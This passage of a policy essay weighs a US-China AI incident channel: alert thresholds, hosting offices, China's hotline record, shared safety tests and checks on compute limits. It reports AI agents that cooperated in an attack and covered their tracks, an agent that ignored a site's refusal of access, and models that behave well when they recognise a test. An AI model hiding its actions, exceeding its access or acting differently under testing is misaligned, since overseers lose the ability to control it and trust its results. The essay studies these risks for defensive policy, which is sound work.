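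Experts have proposed different triggers for an alert. Triolo suggests an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh's proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, would count only events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response.

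| Trigger | Medicare portal, had it been Chinese | Hugging Face | Hospital shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Danger needing an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | No | Arguable | Probably |

A threshold based on harm would probably exclude the Hugging Face attack because the damage was limited. But hundreds of agents cooperated and covered their tracks, which is close to what people mean by loss of control, and the next target might be a power grid. Triolo's trigger would cover the attack, but read literally, it would also require Washington to notify Beijing whenever an American AI agent bypassed a login page within the United States. An office that receives such notices every day will stop reading them carefully.

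An incident channel would work better with two thresholds than with one. Technical staff could exchange notes on minor cases regularly, while an urgent alert would require actual harm or signs that an agent was spreading, hiding or resisting shutdown. Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges anyway, to keep the channel working. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach the two leaders quickly, which would add a third level above these two.

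The experts also disagree about deliberate attacks. Sisson counts them as a category of incident alongside research accidents, but Karson and Koh would have clearly hostile state acts handled elsewhere. Their narrower scope is more realistic, since no government will report its own operation, but a state caught hacking could abuse it by blaming an escaped agent. The victim's best protection is an alert that gives times, network addresses, accounts and the files the agent opened. The victim can compare these with its own logs, which makes a false story much harder to tell.

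But a detailed report can reveal sensitive information about the sender. A full account of the Hugging Face attack would have shown Beijing what OpenAI's agents could do without supervision. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chan proposes "selective sharing", as reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would start with limited information, some of it already public, and share more over time. Limited information would be enough for a case like Hugging Face, where an early message admitting responsibility would have been useful without any technical secrets.

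### Who sits at each end

Neither side has named an office yet. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could host the American end, with CAISI supplying the technical staff. The department already runs the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notifications with Moscow. On the Chinese side, they would pair the foreign ministry with the CAC or let the CAC lead. They prefer civilian agencies because Beijing tends to cut military contacts first when relations worsen.

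Pairing the agencies makes sense, since the diplomats know how to send a message and the technical staff know what it means. But each handover takes time, and procedures can add long delays. Callers on the US-China defence telephone link, for example, have to give 48 hours' notice, while software can copy itself across the world in minutes. Beijing is also 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so each office needs night staff who can judge a technical report and have permission to wake somebody.

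### Will anyone answer?

The teletype line set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963 is an encouraging precedent. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that the two sides used it dozens of times. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War of 1967, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leadership why American aircraft were heading towards the scene. An AI channel would carry similar messages, explaining that alarming activity under way is not meant as an attack.

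Beijing has a worse record of answering.

| Year | Crisis | What happened when Americans called |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | NATO aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Jiang Zemin refuses Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the ambassador |
| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the election | General Mark Milley gets through and reassures his counterpart |
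| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the House speaker, visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China refuses the defence secretary's call |

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons why China is reluctant to use crisis hotlines. Chinese leaders think a reliable hotline encourages American military operations near China by making them feel safer. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain an advantage. And nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Americans before the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. A lower official who talks too early risks being accused of foreign influence.

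The seatbelt argument concerns American patrols that Beijing wants to discourage. It applies less well to AI, because the next escaped agent might come from a Chinese laboratory. The one success in the table also suggests that Chinese officials pick up when they badly want to know what the caller has to say, so they would probably answer a warning that a runaway agent is inside a Chinese power company. Getting an answer would be harder if Washington called to ask about a Chinese model inside an American network. The officials on duty would have strong reasons to say nothing until the leadership had decided how to respond, and the Quincy Institute warns that Americans may misread such delays.

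Written messages would help. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, for a text-only line on which the recipient can acknowledge a message without replying. A duty officer could then confirm receipt within minutes without committing the government to anything. The sender would at least know the warning had arrived, and could add details without waiting for the leadership in Beijing to meet.

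### Incidents at sea

The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea covered routine encounters between the two navies rather than emergencies. After years of collisions and near misses, the navies agreed to signal their intentions and not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships. They reported incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review them. The meetings, conducted mostly by naval officers, continued even when relations were poor in the early 1980s. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build or where they could sail, which made it much easier to accept than arms control.

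A similar agreement for AI could set rules of conduct for agents. Developers might have their agents stop when a website refuses access and identify themselves to the sites they visit, so that a victim knows whom to call. Such rules alone would not have restrained the Medicare agent, which had already ignored a refusal. But an identifying label could have sped up detection, because the Australians might have spotted the agent in their logs before OpenAI did.

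China and the United States have had their own maritime agreement since 1998. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing AI dialogue modeled on it, with a coordinating group and several technical subgroups. These would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up alert procedures, and review each incident afterwards. The review may be the most valuable part. If American and Chinese engineers had reviewed the Medicare case together, they would have seen that something more important than a faster phone line was missing.

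Officers from the two navies met in Shanghai for maritime safety talks from 18 to 20 November 2026, during Trump's visit to Shenzhen, and a separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington at the start of the month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But China often suspends military talks when relations sour, as it did after Pelosi's visit. An AI dialogue built on the same pattern would probably be useful in calm years but stop when the two sides needed it most. That is one more reason to give the alert line its own staff and procedures, so that officials can cancel a meeting without cutting the line.

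### Which tests the two sides can share

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend Sheehan's "parallel" approach, with no concessions in return, for the exchanges on testing that Bessent expects. At a Brookings event in October, reported by China Daily, Sheehan said the two sides could discuss topics such as tests for loss of control, tests for models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and sandboxes that can contain a model.

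A model that recognises a test can pass it without being safe. Suppose testers put an agent in an imitation company network and leave it a way to copy itself to another machine. If the network looks fake, the agent may behave well because it has noticed the test. Testers can check for this by running the same task in a crude imitation and in a realistic one. If the agent tries to escape in 1 per cent of the crude runs and 12 per cent of the realistic ones (invented figures), its suspicion has lowered the crude test's result. The United States would lose nothing if a Chinese laboratory learned this technique and got more accurate results from its tests.

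Other exchanges are riskier, because a good test can also be a tool.

| What one side shares | What the other side gains | Risk to the side that shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox designs | Safer tests at home | Low, once it has fixed known flaws |
| Ways to tell whether a model recognises a test | More honest results | Low |
| Pass marks and reporting formats | Results that both sides can compare | Low |
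| Techniques that make a model follow instructions | Safer models, and better products | Medium |
| Hacking exercises with automatic scoring | A test, and a way to train a better hacker | High |
| Detailed questions about biological weapons | A test, and hints about what matters | High |
| Results for unreleased models | A warning, and a view of the other side's best work | High |

The hacking exercises are the clearest example, because a model can learn to break into networks by attempting them and having a program score the results, which is how DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned mathematics. Techniques for making models follow instructions also have two uses. OpenAI's training with human feedback made its models less likely to produce harmful text and much more pleasant to use, which helped turn them into a product. MacCarthy and Schonander include such techniques among the subjects for exchange,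 and American companies might object more strongly to sharing them than to sharing a sandbox design.

The two governments could start by testing the same open-weight model separately and comparing their results. If CAISI found that the model completed 40 per cent of a set of public hacking tasks and a Chinese institute found 15 per cent, the difference would have to come from their methods. The Chinese testers may have allowed fewer attempts, for instance, or given the model poorer tools. Each side would learn something about the quality of its tests without revealing anything about its own secret models.

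### Checking a promise about training

Exchanging testing methods does not commit anyone to use them. If the two governments agreed to restraints, each would want to check what the other's developers were doing, which is much harder than exchanging methods.

Suppose both sides promised not to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations before it had passed certain tests. (Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is about two-thirds of that.) An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40 per cent of its top speed. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

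- one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations
- a run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,000 chips

With cooling and other equipment, those chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, which is more power than 30,000 American homes use. Neither country could easily hide a site of that size, because satellite images and electricity records could reveal it.

Hiding the training run would be easier. The same chips can train a model or serve chatbot users, and the two uses look much alike from outside, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model spends much of its training generating answers. A developer could also use 8,000 chips for a year instead of 32,000 for three months. And a fixed compute limit would become a poorer guide to capability as methods improved. Kimi K2.5, for example, came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute.

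Counting a country's chips would let inspectors estimate the upper limit on how much AI training it could do. Washington can count the chips that American companies sell legally, but not the ones that smugglers move or Huawei makes. The number it cannot count is growing. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 while China built up its own chip industry, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. A full count would require Beijing's help, which is unlikely while the export controls remain.

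Inspections inside data centres could establish more. In one proposed technique, chips regularly save a short fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer later gives inspectors a record of the run, including its data, its settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run and check that the results match the fingerprints. This would spare them from watching the whole run, but it would require chips that both sides trusted and access to training data that companies guard closely. Rival states have never tried this kind of inspection with AI.

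### Checking a promise about release

Promises about release are easier to check, especially for open-weight models. If China agreed that its companies would not publish the weights of any model above a certain score on a hacking test, CAISI could download each new model and run the test itself, as it did with GLM-5.2. It would discover a violation within days, but copies already downloaded could not be recalled. Foreign testers could buy access to a model that runs on a company's servers, but they could not be sure that other customers were getting the same version.

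Neither method works for a model that a company or an army keeps private. This weakness is extreme in the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong model for AI at this stage. He thinks the two sides see the risks too differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He would work on standards, principles and guidelines instead. His point about data is strong, since the two governments have not yet even agreed on what they would count.

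### Is it worth talking?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He reasoned that China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Chan, the most hopeful of the three, wanted a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents, and considered both feasible.

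They disagree less than it seems, since none of them expected a treaty soon and all of them saw some use in talking. The more serious objections come from people who think talks could do harm. In Congress, this argument does not follow party lines, according to Semafor. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to a dialogue but wanted to see the details, while some of his colleagues thought it could backfire.

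Some fear that Beijing would use the talks to collect information. Former American officials reply that Washington would also gain valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a fair answer for a general discussion of risks, but a weaker one for test results, because the country with the stronger models gives away more when both sides describe their best work. American negotiators can address this by sharing methods and withholding results for unreleased models.

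Another fear is that a dialogue would let Beijing look responsible while its companies race ahead. Freeman and McFarland provide some support for this, finding that China values negotiating crisis mechanisms as a way to repair relations but rarely uses them in an actual crisis. Beijing might also demand something in return for taking part. Karson and Koh reply that a government that sees its own benefit in the channel has no reason to use it as leverage. They would also keep the channel voluntary and limited to communication, so that Washington would lose very little if Beijing were insincere. That reply works as long as American officials do not slow their own precautions or loosen export controls because the talks are going well.

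The Trump administration has a different worry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but insists that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). A channel that only carries warnings would be far from global governance. The administration might be more resistant to a domestic duty to report incidents, because it dislikes regulating AI, even though foreigners would have no say in it. Without such a duty, the American side would depend on companies to report their own incidents voluntarily.

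The most serious danger may be false confidence in the line. A president who believes it works might wait for an answer while an AI agent spreads, or take silence as a sign of guilt. Regular tests are a simple protection. Operators on the Washington-Moscow line sent each other test messages every hour, so they knew quickly when a cable had failed. On an AI line, the two governments could also run drills with an invented incident, in which the side receiving the message had to acknowledge it and reach a technical expert within an hour. If Beijing stopped answering the drills, Washington would find out before it needed the line.
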